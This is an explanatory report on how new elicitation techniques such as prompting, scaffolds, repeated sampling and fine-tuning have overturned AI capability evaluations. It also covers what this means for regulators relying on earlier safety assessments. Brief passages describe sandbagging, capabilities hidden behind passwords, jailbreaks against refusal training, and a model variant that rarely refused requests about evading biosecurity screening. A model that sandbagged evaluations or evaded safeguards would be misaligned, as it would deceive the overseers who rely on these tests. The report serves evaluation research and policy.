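# Why new elicitation techniques can overturn AI capability evaluations, and how regulators should treat earlier safety assessments

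## What does a capability evaluation measure, and what is elicitation?

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Developers, government institutes and independent testing groups run these tests, often to judge whether a model could cause serious harm or help a person cause it, for instance by breaking into computer networks or guiding someone through making a biological weapon. The results influence decisions about release. A law or company policy may set a capability threshold, the level of ability above which more protection is required, and a developer whose model tests below the threshold can usually release it with fewer precautions.

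A model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. Its performance can improve for years without any change to the file, because performance also depends on the instructions people write, the software they connect to the model and the amount of computation they let it use. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test measured and what the same model can do with better elicitation. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 paper that compares elicitation techniques, notes that researchers have elicited hidden capabilities from models in many cases, sometimes long after release. A regulator who approved such a model based on an older test has to decide whether that prior assessment, meaning a safety finding that predates the new technique, still stands.

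### The four steps of an evaluation

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, divides a capability evaluation into four steps. The evaluator specifies a measure of harm, builds a stand-in task, elicits the model's abilities on that task, and extrapolates from the result to the harm.

To define a harm such as a bioweapon attack, the evaluator has to specify who does what with the model. In one scenario from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), terrorists ask a chatbot for a detailed recipe. Nobody can safely test that directly, so the evaluator picks a stand-in, called a "proxy task". *Safety Cases* gives the example of correctly answering more than half of a set of questions about bioweapon development. Evaluators now also use more demanding proxy tasks. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner,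 2026) quotes one from the safety documentation for the models that OpenAI released in November 2026. Working alone in a simulated laboratory, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-tiered assessment to validate its first findings.

Next, the evaluator tries to get the model's best performance on the stand-in, then uses the result to judge whether the model could contribute to the harm. If the model fails the questions even with help, the evaluator infers that the model could not have supplied the recipe.

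That last inference can go wrong for reasons unrelated to elicitation. The biochemist Steph Batalis treats evaluations as laboratory experiments, which support claims only about the conditions the experimenter set up. Many people who cannot name the capital of Laos can pick Vientiane from a list that also offers London, Paris and Rome, so multiple-choice and open questions provide different evidence about what someone knows. Similarly, Batalis points out in *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026) that a model's success at spotting errors planted in published laboratory protocols is not direct evidence that it can help a user rescue a failed experiment. A test that better matches the real task fixes this kind of mismatch, but weak elicitation can produce a misleadingly low score even when the match is perfect.

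Redwood Research defines the output of a capability evaluation as an upper bound on how badly a model will score on the measure of harm in a particular deployment. Many published results don't meet this demanding definition. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, says a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation behind it is a claim about a testing configuration. A model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, also depends on the tools and budget evaluators use to measure it.

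### Kinds of elicitation

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists most of the common techniques in UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. With one plain example of each, they are:

- Prompting means choosing the words of the request. An evaluator might tell the model to break a problem into parts and plan its approach, where a casual user would just ask for the answer.
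- Tools let the model act on something outside itself. With a Python interpreter, a model can run a calculation that it would otherwise have to estimate.
- A scaffold is software around a model that lets it plan, use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. A simple one runs the program the model has written, feeds back the error message and requests a repair, again and again until the program works. Some scaffolds run several copies of the model that criticise each other's work.
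- Sampling and selecting means generating many answers and keeping the best. An evaluator could collect fifty attempts at a mathematical proof and keep whichever one passes an automatic checker.
- Test-time compute is the computation a model spends while working on a task, usually counted in tokens (pieces of text). Raising the limit from ten thousand tokens to a million gives the model room to abandon a failed approach and start over.
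- Fine-tuning is further training on a modest number of examples. A red team, meaning a group of testers who play the attacker, might carry out the stand-in task themselves, record each step and train the model on the recordings.

Evaluators combine these techniques freely. All are post-training enhancements, a wider category that covers any technique that improves a model after its main training at a small fraction of the training cost. Researchers sometimes express the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would have given the same result. Fine-tuning is harder to classify as elicitation because it changes the model's weights and, with enough examples, teaches a skill instead of revealing one. Evaluators use it anyway because a determined user with access to the weights could do the same.

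Some elicitation work removes obstacles to a model's performance. A model may underperform because its training has made it averse to dangerous topics, or because it imitates how a human would respond instead of working out the best approach. It may also underperform deliberately, which is called sandbagging. Developers therefore often test a "helpful-only" version, trained to comply with every request. Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. One is to bound what a human adversary could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning the model. The other is to bound what the model might do of its own accord if conditions in deployment unlock behaviour that the test did not. Most overturned evaluations concern the human adversary, who has better techniques than the tester had.

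### Why a failure proves less than a success

A developer can show that a model has a dangerous capability by demonstrating it. Showing that a model lacks one is harder, as Clymer and colleagues observe, because the model may have a capability that the testers' prompts did not elicit.

A little notation makes the asymmetry exact. Write $s(e)$ for the model's success rate on a task under elicitation procedure $e$, and let $E$ be the set of procedures that a user with some given skill and budget could apply. What matters for misuse is the best of them:

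$$C = \max_{e \in E} s(e)$$

A test uses one procedure, $e_0$, or at most a handful. Since $s(e_0) \le C$ always holds, the score is only a lower bound on $C$, and a bad score doesn't rule out a high $C$. The set $E$ also grows as people publish new techniques and computation gets cheaper, so $C$ can rise from one year to the next even if the weights don't change.

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 60 independent tries at a task and it fails every time. If the true success rate under that procedure were $p$, the chance of 60 straight failures would be $(1-p)^{60}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives

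$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

so the evaluator can say, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 5%. A true rate of 10% would produce 60 failures in a row only about twice in a thousand such experiments.

The bound is weaker than it looks, even if its assumptions hold. A model with a true success rate of 1% would fail all 60 tries more than half the time, yet a user who made 500 tries and could recognise a success would have an above 99% chance of finding at least one. More testing reduces this problem, since 600 failures with no successes would lower the bound to about 0.5%.

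More testing of the same kind does not address the other limitation, because the calculation concerns only $s(e_0)$. If the scaffold cut off long outputs before the model could finish, all 60 tries would fail for that reason, and so would the next 600. With a different scaffold, the model might succeed four times in ten, and no statistical analysis of the 60 failures could rule that out. To conclude from these failures that the model cannot do the task, an evaluator needs a separate argument that the procedure was close to the best available, and whether elicitation can ever support such an argument is in dispute.

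When METR, an independent organisation that measures AI capabilities, tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in 2024, it found that neither performed better on its autonomy and AI research tasks than the best public model it had already evaluated. But METR also said it could not confidently put an upper limit on the two models' capabilities.

Even a success proves a capability only on the task tested, and only if the answer had not leaked into the training data. An incomplete test also does not justify assuming the worst. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic failure modes, argues that evaluation gaps in general create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists.

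### Three claims behind an approval

An approval can rest on the claim that the model cannot do the harmful thing, that it will not, or that something stops users from getting it done. People often use "safe" for all three, although the evidence for each is different and a new elicitation technique affects each differently.

Capability evaluations are used to support claims that a model is unable to do something dangerous. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) defines inability strictly, as the model being unable to perform the dangerous action even if it had sufficient motivation and nothing else stood in its way. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rated the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development as very low, on the grounds that the model could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks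 from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had saturated (the model scored too near the top for them to be informative), so the company relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. Such a survey has the same weakness as a test, because the staff could judge the model only from what they had seen it do with the tools and working habits they had at the time.

Propensity is a model's tendency to do harm when it can. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses "safety eval" only for tests of propensity, not for tests of specific capabilities, so a good score on such an eval is no evidence about what the model can do.

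Safeguards are measures that stop a capable model from being used for harm, such as refusal training, filters or restricted access. (Refusal training borders on propensity because it changes how the model tends to respond.) Testers can measure safeguards separately from capability. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, tested several configurations of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra built on the same underlying weights, including one with no biological safeguards and others with the full set. It found mixed changes in capability from earlier models and no distinct jump. The notable problem was in the safeguards, and the capability benchmarks alone would not have exposed it. With the external filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated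 variant that refused every request on the test.

A new elicitation technique can directly disprove a claim that a model is unable to do a task. If someone finds a scaffold under which the model completes the task, the claim is false, and it was already false on the day of the approval if users could have obtained that scaffold then. Claims about control measures and propensity are affected less directly. A filter that blocks requests about pathogens still blocks them however well the model can now plan. But Clymer and colleagues point out that an argument from control measures includes an inability claim, namely that users and models cannot evade the measures, and a technique that makes a model better at evading a monitor would undermine it. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its refusal training, attacks the safeguard itself. Propensity results can also fail to carry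 over, because a new scaffold puts the model in situations the testers never sampled.

Approvals that rest on a model's inability to do something are the most exposed, for two main reasons. First, the claim covers every procedure a realistic user might apply, so a single counterexample defeats it, and anyone can find one without the developer doing anything. Second, the finding of inability is often the reason for requiring fewer safeguards, so if it proves wrong, few other protections may be in place. Clymer and colleagues accept that a red team will probably not find the best scaffold for a given task. They suggest that developers either show a safety margin between the measured capability and the threshold, to allow for later gains, or watch for progress in scaffolding and withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous. Watching requires a reassessment trigger, an event or date that obliges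 someone to test an approved model again. Withdrawal works only if the weights are secure, so it is no use for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded.

Inability can still justify approval when a model falls well short of a threshold. Clymer and colleagues rate it as potentially strong evidence, and give GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as an example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Inability is harder to rely on when a model is just under a threshold. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would rely on inability at first and lose that argument as their systems crossed successive thresholds. By November 2026 that had partly happened. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol "Critical" for cybersecurity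 and "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, so in those areas the case for release has to rest on safeguards and propensity. For AI self-improvement, only Astra reached "High". Sol's lower rating is still a finding of inability, and a better scaffold could overturn it without any change to Sol.

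## Which past estimates of AI capability were overturned by new techniques?

Between 2020 and 2024, researchers repeatedly took a model that had done badly on a test, changed only how they used it, and got a much higher score. Most of the tests covered harmless skills such as school arithmetic, medical exam questions and visual puzzles. Two covered hacking, where earlier evaluators had drawn reassuring conclusions from the low scores.

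### Examples in the prompt

In 2020, developers usually fine-tuned a language model on thousands of examples to make it good at a task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead put examples in the prompt of OpenAI's GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, without changing its weights. They compared zero-shot prompts, which contain only an instruction, with one-shot prompts, which add a solved example, and few-shot prompts, which typically add 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

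Adding examples to a prompt can raise a model's score without revealing a new skill. Brown and colleagues note that an instruction without examples may leave the expected format unclear even to a person, which makes some zero-shot tests "unfairly hard". They also found that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often grew with model size. A year earlier, a much smaller model tested in a similar way scored only 4% on a different question set, so a technique that looks useless on one generation of models can work on the next.

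Few-shot prompting soon became a standard way to test language models. By 2022 it was itself producing underestimates.

### Room for working

GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. Large models did badly on it with ordinary few-shot prompts, which showed them questions followed directly by answers. In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added written-out reasoning before the answer in each of eight examples. Without any change to the models' weights, accuracy rose from 17.9% to 56.9% for Google's PaLM, from 15.6% to 46.9% for a version of GPT-3, and from 19.7% to 63.1% for Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code. Earlier work had used "scratchpads" for intermediate computations, which the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes as focused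 on computer programs.

The technique works because of how a language model produces text. It writes one token at a time, and for each token it passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). If the model has to answer at once, it must work out the whole solution in one pass through the stack. In one example from Wei and colleagues, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. Under standard prompting, the model answered 27. With chain-of-thought prompting, it first wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9.

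Writing down the 3 has two effects. The number becomes part of the input, so the model can read it on later passes instead of working it out again. Each new token also starts another trip through the stack. For a model with $L$ layers that writes $n$ tokens of working, the longest possible chain of dependent steps before the answer grows from $L$ to

$$L(n+1)$$

With 30 tokens of working, GPT-3's limit rises from 96 layers to 2,976.

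Wei and colleagues tried to separate these effects using LaMDA, another Google model, which scored 6.5% with standard prompts and 14.3% with chain of thought. When they had it write a row of dots instead of its working, it scored 6.4%. The dots gave the model extra passes, but each pass produced only another dot, so no partial result was fed back into the first layer. Putting the reasoning after the answer gave 6.1%, which is evidence against the idea that the working merely helps the model retrieve relevant facts. In this experiment, extra computation helped only when the model could use it to write down something useful.

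The technique also lowered some scores. A 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fell from 4.0% to 2.4% on GSM8K, and the largest one lost six points on a test of common sense. Results also depended on who wrote the examples. Two of the paper's authors could not write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that got it to do so perfectly. If only the first two had tried, the paper could have reported that the model could not do the task. Wei and colleagues concluded that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what a large model can do.

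### One added sentence

Four months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) showed that the worked examples were not essential. Adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer raised the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier arithmetic set. The sentence also produced large gains in the original GPT-3 models, which were then about two years old. This is probably the clearest early case of a technique revealing an ability in a model long after its release.

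The wording mattered a good deal. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrasings on MultiArith. The model scored 17.7% with no added phrase, 57.5% with "Let's think" alone, 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel.", and 13.1% with "It's a beautiful day".

Their results also show that a faulty baseline can look like a hidden ability. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions, so guessing should get about half of them right. With one way of extracting the final answer, the model scored 12.7% without the added sentence and 54.8% with it, an apparent gain of 42 points. With a more ordinary answer prompt, it scored 54.3% without the sentence and 52.3% with it, so nearly all of the apparent gain came from fixing the answer format. The same check on GSM8K still shows a large gain, from 12.5% without the sentence to 40.5% with it. When someone reports a large revision, it is worth checking whether the old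 score was low because the test was faulty.

BIG-Bench Hard, which Suzgun and colleagues assembled in 2022, comes close to a direct test of how long negative findings about AI capability last. It is drawn from BIG-Bench, which has over 200 tasks, and models had already beaten the average human rater on 65% of them, according to *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023). Suzgun and colleagues kept tasks on which the best reported model had not done so. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) explains that 23 tasks remained after they applied further filters, such as the number of examples and the scoring method. Each task was in effect a published finding that models fell short of people. When they retested the tasks with chain-of-thought prompts, Codex beat the average human rater on most of them.

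Some of these tasks were weak evidence of whether a model had the skill they were meant to test. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which presents a harder successor, points out that a model could solve some of them by shortcut. In a task about naming shapes from drawing commands, the answer was "triangle" whenever the commands contained three straight lines. A model that passes such a task after a prompt change may be using the shortcut instead of the skill.

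### A general model against medical specialists

By 2023 many researchers assumed that a general model could not match specialist models in medicine without specialised training. Google's Med-PaLM 2, which had that training, scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored 81.4% with a simple five-example prompt. In November 2023, about eight months after GPT-4's release, Nori, Lee and colleagues raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% with a method they named Medprompt (*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*).

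Medprompt combines techniques that already existed. For each exam question, software finds the five most similar questions in a training set and shows them to GPT-4 with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote earlier, leaving out any reasoning that led to a wrong answer. GPT-4 then answers the question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the software takes the most frequent answer. The reasoning steps added 3.4 points, the largest part of the gain. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 scored 86.9% with its own worked examples and 83.8% with examples written by clinical experts.

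To check whether they had tuned the method to the test questions, Nori and colleagues set aside a fifth of each dataset until the end. The average score was 91.3% on those questions and 90.6% on the rest, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the results. They could not rule out that GPT-4 had seen some questions in training, and they warn that multiple-choice scores do not show that a model would be useful in a clinic. The result still overturned the claim that specialised training was necessary for top scores on these exams.

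### Thousands of attempts at a puzzle

Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI benchmark shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on a contest built around the benchmark, says that attempts to beat it with language models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4 had failed. In June 2024, about a month after OpenAI released GPT-4o, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research used the model to reach 50% on the public test set. As he describes in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), he had it write around 8,000 short programs per puzzle, then chose one that gave the right output on all the example pairs. The work took six days and cost around $40,000.

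The contest's organisers later tested GPT-4o with a plain prompt. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), it scored 9% on the public puzzles and 5% on an unpublished set, whereas Greenblatt's method scored 43% using 2,048 programs per puzzle. Greenblatt estimated that each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points to the score.

He first called the result the state of the art because the previous record was 34%. Readers soon pointed out that this record came from a harder, private set of puzzles and that the earlier system had done about as well as his on the public ones, so he amended the post. The correction affects the comparison with other systems but not the elicitation gap, which compares GPT-4o with itself.

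Others disputed whether GPT-4o deserved the credit. One commenter argued that a person had devised the solution and handed part of the work to the model. Greenblatt replied that giving a model structure, examples and many tries does not mean that he did the thinking. The answer matters little to a regulator worried about misuse, because a person could use a model and some software to do harm. It matters more to a regulator worried about what a model might do by itself. Greenblatt also thought that gains of this size on ARC-AGI might not transfer to more important and realistic tasks.

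### Two hacking benchmarks

In April 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, which included tests of whether models could find and trigger flaws in small programs. CyberSecEval 2 concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. The flaw-finding test required an immediate answer in a fixed format and allowed no reasoning. Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, reported on a scaffold called Naptime that gave models room to reason, ordinary software tools and several independent attempts.

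On one category of test, scored from 0 to 1, GPT-4 Turbo rose from 0.05 in Meta's paper to 1.00 with the new scaffold and 20 attempts. The extra attempts explain little of this gain, since 20 attempts with Meta's original prompt scored only 0.20, while a single attempt with the new scaffold scored 0.71. Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of the smaller models, had scored low largely because it had not been told the goal. Adding a sentence that stated the goal raised its score from 0.26 to 0.72.

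The improvement in the other category was smaller than the announced rise from 0.24 to 0.76. Glazunov and Brand noticed that some of the tasks had an easy solution that the test's designers had not intended. After they fixed this, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55 with the scaffold and 20 attempts. With the original prompt, the same number of attempts and a more reliable way of detecting success, it scored 0.32. On a single attempt, the two set-ups scored nearly the same, at 0.32 and 0.26.

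Glazunov and Brand thought substantial progress was still needed before such tools would affect security researchers' daily work, partly because isolated exercises leave out the problem of deciding where to look. They did not conclude that the models were dangerous. So the low scores were wrong, but Meta's broader judgement about the models of early 2024 may still have been right.

In December 2024 the nonprofit Palisade Research reported a similar revision on InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level hacking exercises in which the model must find hidden text. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports solving 95% of the tasks, compared with 29%, 40% and 72% in earlier work. These figures come from different models and slightly different sets of tasks, and the 95% result used OpenAI's o1-preview for planning, so the comparison overstates what elicitation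 alone achieved.

The results for GPT-4o alone give a cleaner comparison. With the benchmark's original set-up, it solved 30% of the tasks in one attempt and 50% in ten. With better prompts, more tools, more turns and five attempts, it solved 92%. Scores rose steadily over a few weeks of work, without elaborate engineering.

Memorised answers may account for some of the success. When Turtayev and colleagues told the agent to submit answers without solving anything, it got nine tasks right, although seven looked easy. If all nine are excluded, GPT-4o still solved at least 70 of the remaining 76. The training data may still have helped in subtler ways, and the researchers suspect that it included at least part of the benchmark.

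### How large the revisions were, and how typical

Each row below compares a model with itself under different elicitation.

| Model and test | Before | After | Main change | Time between results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, TriviaQA | 64.3% | 71.2% | Examples in the prompt | Same study, 2020 |
| PaLM, GSM8K | 17.9% | 56.9% | Examples with written reasoning | Same study, 2022 |
| text-davinci-002, GSM8K | 10.4% | 40.7% | One added sentence | Same study, 2022 |
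| GPT-4, MedQA | 81.4% | 90.2% | Medprompt | About eight months |
| GPT-4o, ARC-AGI | 5% to 9% | 43% | Thousands of programs, checked automatically | Plain score published three months after the method |
| GPT-4 Turbo, CyberSecEval 2 (first category) | 0.05 | 1.00 | Reasoning, tools and 20 attempts | Two months |
| GPT-4o, InterCode-CTF | 30% | 92% | Prompts, tools, more turns and five attempts | Weeks, within one project |

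In several rows the same people measured both scores, so the table understates how long an ability can go unnoticed. It is also a poor guide to how often new techniques work, because people publish successes but rarely write up prompts that made no difference.

Selection of this kind can mislead in two ways. A researcher who tries many prompts and reports the best will partly be reporting luck. If the true success rate is $p$ and the test has $N$ questions, chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of

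$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

If 20 prompts are equally good and their errors are independent, the one that scores best will score about 1.9 standard deviations too high on average. For GPT-4 on MedQA's 1,273 questions, that is about 2 points, compared with a gain of 8.8. For GPT-4o on InterCode-CTF's 85 usable tasks, it is about 9 points, compared with a gain of 62. Luck cannot explain these revisions, though it could easily produce a five-point improvement on a small test.

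The other distortion is harder to correct because it affects which cases become known at all. A few published failures illustrate the kind of case that is missing. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) found no overall benefit from chain-of-thought prompts on a group of reasoning tests, and every model did worse with them on one of the tests. Turtayev and colleagues tried a method that explores several lines of attack in parallel, but it did no better than their simpler agent.

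An elicitation technique can fail even when the model has the ability being tested. *The Elicitation Game* tested several techniques on models whose abilities researchers had deliberately hidden behind a password. Prompting recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from the models researchers had made hardest to unlock.

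These cases show that a plain test can miss most of what a model can do, but they don't support a general rule such as "expect scores to triple". The largest jumps came on multi-step tasks where the first test did not allow working space, tools or repeated attempts. GPT-4 already did well on MedQA, so there was much less room for improvement.

### Reasoning without the prompt

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models. Their training rewards working step by step, and they do this before answering without being told to. ARC Prize describes o1 as applying the "let's think step by step" idea both in training and in use. Later studies found that adding that instruction to a reasoning model's prompt makes little difference. In 2022 step-by-step reasoning helped only models with around 100 billion parameters, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)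 notes that the necessary size has been shrinking as developers fine-tune models for it.

A plain test should therefore miss less of a reasoning model's capability than of an older model's. With the same baseline prompt, o1-preview scored 21.2% on the public ARC-AGI puzzles and GPT-4o scored 9%. On InterCode-CTF's original set-up, o1-preview scored 57% and GPT-4o scored 30%. The models may differ in other ways, so training in step-by-step reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

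The evidence suggests that elicitation gains have moved into training, test-time compute and scaffolds, though gains from the most famous prompt have mostly run out. o1-preview took 70 hours on 400 ARC-AGI puzzles that GPT-4o finished in 30 minutes. ARC Prize concluded that once computation can vary, no single benchmark score is objective, because the score depends on how much computation the tester allows.

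Search like Greenblatt's has also become a source of training data. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a system that fine-tunes a model on records of its own searches to improve its results on the original puzzles. Scaffolds still improve on what trained models do unaided. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports that a system that searches for answers and judges them scored 72.9% on a harder version of the benchmark. At the time, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% at less than half the cost per puzzle.

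How a technique improves a model matters to regulators because it affects whether the model is tested again. When developers train a technique into a model, they produce new weights, and a new release normally gets its own evaluation. Scaffolds and larger computing budgets can improve a model without a new release to prompt another test. A tight token limit can also make a reasoning model answer before it has done its working, as models tested on GSM8K did before 2022.

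## How much does the result depend on prompts, scaffolds and computing budget?

Chain-of-thought prompts added 39 points to PaLM's score on GSM8K, and Medprompt added about 9 to GPT-4's on MedQA. A point can be much harder to gain on one test than on another, so comparing techniques across tests requires a common unit. To find out which test conditions matter most, researchers need experiments that change one condition and hold the model fixed. Most large experiments of this kind date from 2026.

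### Gains measured in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made the first attempt to put a wide range of post-training enhancements on one scale. They used training compute as the unit because models trained with more of it generally do better on most tests. Their calculation of compute-equivalent gain has four steps:

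1. Measure the performance $p$ of a model trained with compute $C$, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance $p^*$ of a model trained with the same compute $C$, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute $C'$ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach $p^*$.
4. Divide the second amount of compute by the first:

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

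The definition assumes efficient training, meaning that no smaller amount of compute would have given the same performance.

The third step is the hard one because nobody trains a new large model just to find $C'$. Davidson and colleagues instead searched published papers for cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it. On GSM8K, for example, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM with chain-of-thought prompts outscored the 540-billion-parameter PaLM with ordinary prompts. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so their compute ratio equals their size ratio, 540/62, or about 9.

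Where they found no such pair, they sometimes extrapolated from a trend. One enhancement concerned a verifier, a second model that rates candidate solutions to maths problems. Training the verifier on human checks of every step, instead of only the final answer, raised accuracy by 8 points. A model with about 200 times more training compute had gained 20 points without this change. If equal multiples of compute always add equal numbers of points, the 8-point improvement is worth

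$$200^{8/20} \approx 8$$

times the training compute.

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. A 6-billion-parameter model beat a 175-billion-parameter one on GSM8K when a verifier picked the best of 100 candidate answers, a gain of more than 26. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The compute needed to run the model varied far more, from no increase with some techniques to about 200 times as much per answer when picking from 100 candidates. Davidson and colleagues pointed out that few organisations can afford to train a frontier model but many can afford to enhance one. They advised developers to treat test results as lower bounds and to leave a safety margin.

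Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and put little confidence in any single one of these estimates. The largest PaLM model had been trained on too little text for its size, which made it a weak comparison and inflated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. When Davidson's team repeated the calculation with accuracy figures that Lanham and colleagues had published for other models, the gain on seven datasets was only 1.2 to 2. (An eighth dataset gave a meaningless result because the larger model did worse than the smaller one.) The seven datasets involved less mathematics, so the lower figures don't show that the original estimate for arithmetic was too high by the same factor.

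The number can also be high because more training barely helps on that test, which makes almost any improvement look enormous. Google fine-tuned its Minerva model on scientific papers and had it take a majority vote among many answers. The extrapolation gave this model a gain of 1.2 million on one maths test. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these estimates implausible.

Gains are also often narrow. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, showed a gain above 20 on factual and arithmetic questions but none on translation, even though it had a translation tool. Separate gains also can't be assumed to multiply when techniques are combined. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns, but too few papers reported results for both single and combined techniques to check.

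The unit works worst for scaffolds, which are now among the most important enhancements. A language model with no tools can't browse a website or run a program, however much compute went into its training, so for many agent tasks no value of $C'$ exists. Evaluators have to measure a scaffold's effect by running the same model in several scaffolds and comparing the scores.

### Same model, different scaffold

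Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, made this comparison with five models and three scaffolds. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace used 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each question, and registered predictions before collecting data.

The simplest scaffold was ReAct, in which the model takes an action, looks at the result and chooses the next action. In the second, Planner-Actor-Rater, the model acts as a planner that splits up the task, an actor that does the pieces and a rater that decides whether the work needs revision. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

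The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds. It excludes runs that failed because of a fault in the software connecting to Anthropic's models.

| Model | Level 1 gap | Level 2 gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

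Opus has the largest gap, with 56% of the harder questions answered correctly using ReAct and 84% using Planner-Actor-Rater. Each gap is the best of three scores minus the worst, which can't be negative, so chance alone would produce some gap in every row. The smallest gaps may be mostly noise, but the larger ones are well beyond what chance would produce.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. Among Anthropic's three models, the gap between scaffolds shrank steadily from Haiku to Opus on the easier questions but didn't shrink on the harder ones. Planner-Actor-Rater clearly beat ReAct at level 2 for the Anthropic models, but its advantage for Gemini and GPT-5.5 was too small to distinguish from zero. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the scaffold that worked best for one company's model will work best for another's.

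Better elicitation didn't always cost more. On the harder questions, Gemini with planner-then-executor was the most accurate combination, at 86%, and the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer. Averaged over the five models, ReAct made about three times as many tool calls as planner-then-executor on the same questions and recovered from errors less often.

The study has three weaknesses that bear on the 28-point figure. First, 348 of the 6,255 planned runs are missing, and they affect half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level. If the failed runs count as wrong answers, the Opus gap falls from 28 points to 14.

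ReAct also had a different kind of web browser and no text editor, so comparisons with it mix the effects of tools and scaffold structure. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools and helped Opus by similar amounts, so part of the 28 points may come from the tools. But structure can matter by itself, since Haiku got only 23% of the easier questions right with planner-then-executor, clearly worse than with Planner-Actor-Rater.

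Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off to save money. Reasoning models plan before they answer, so a scaffold that makes them write a plan may add less when reasoning is on. The study did not test this, and the gaps in performance it reports may not hold for models as people normally use them.

A comparison by METR in February 2026 found much smaller differences. METR measures time horizons mostly with ReAct and its own scaffold, Triframe, in which some copies of the model propose actions and others rate them. Sceptics had asked whether commercial coding tools, which companies had spent far more effort improving, would reveal longer horizons. METR therefore tested Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex.

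METR repeatedly resampled its results and recalculated the time horizons to check whether differences between scaffolds could be due to chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe, METR's own scaffold, in only 14.5%, so Triframe was, if anything, better. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result.

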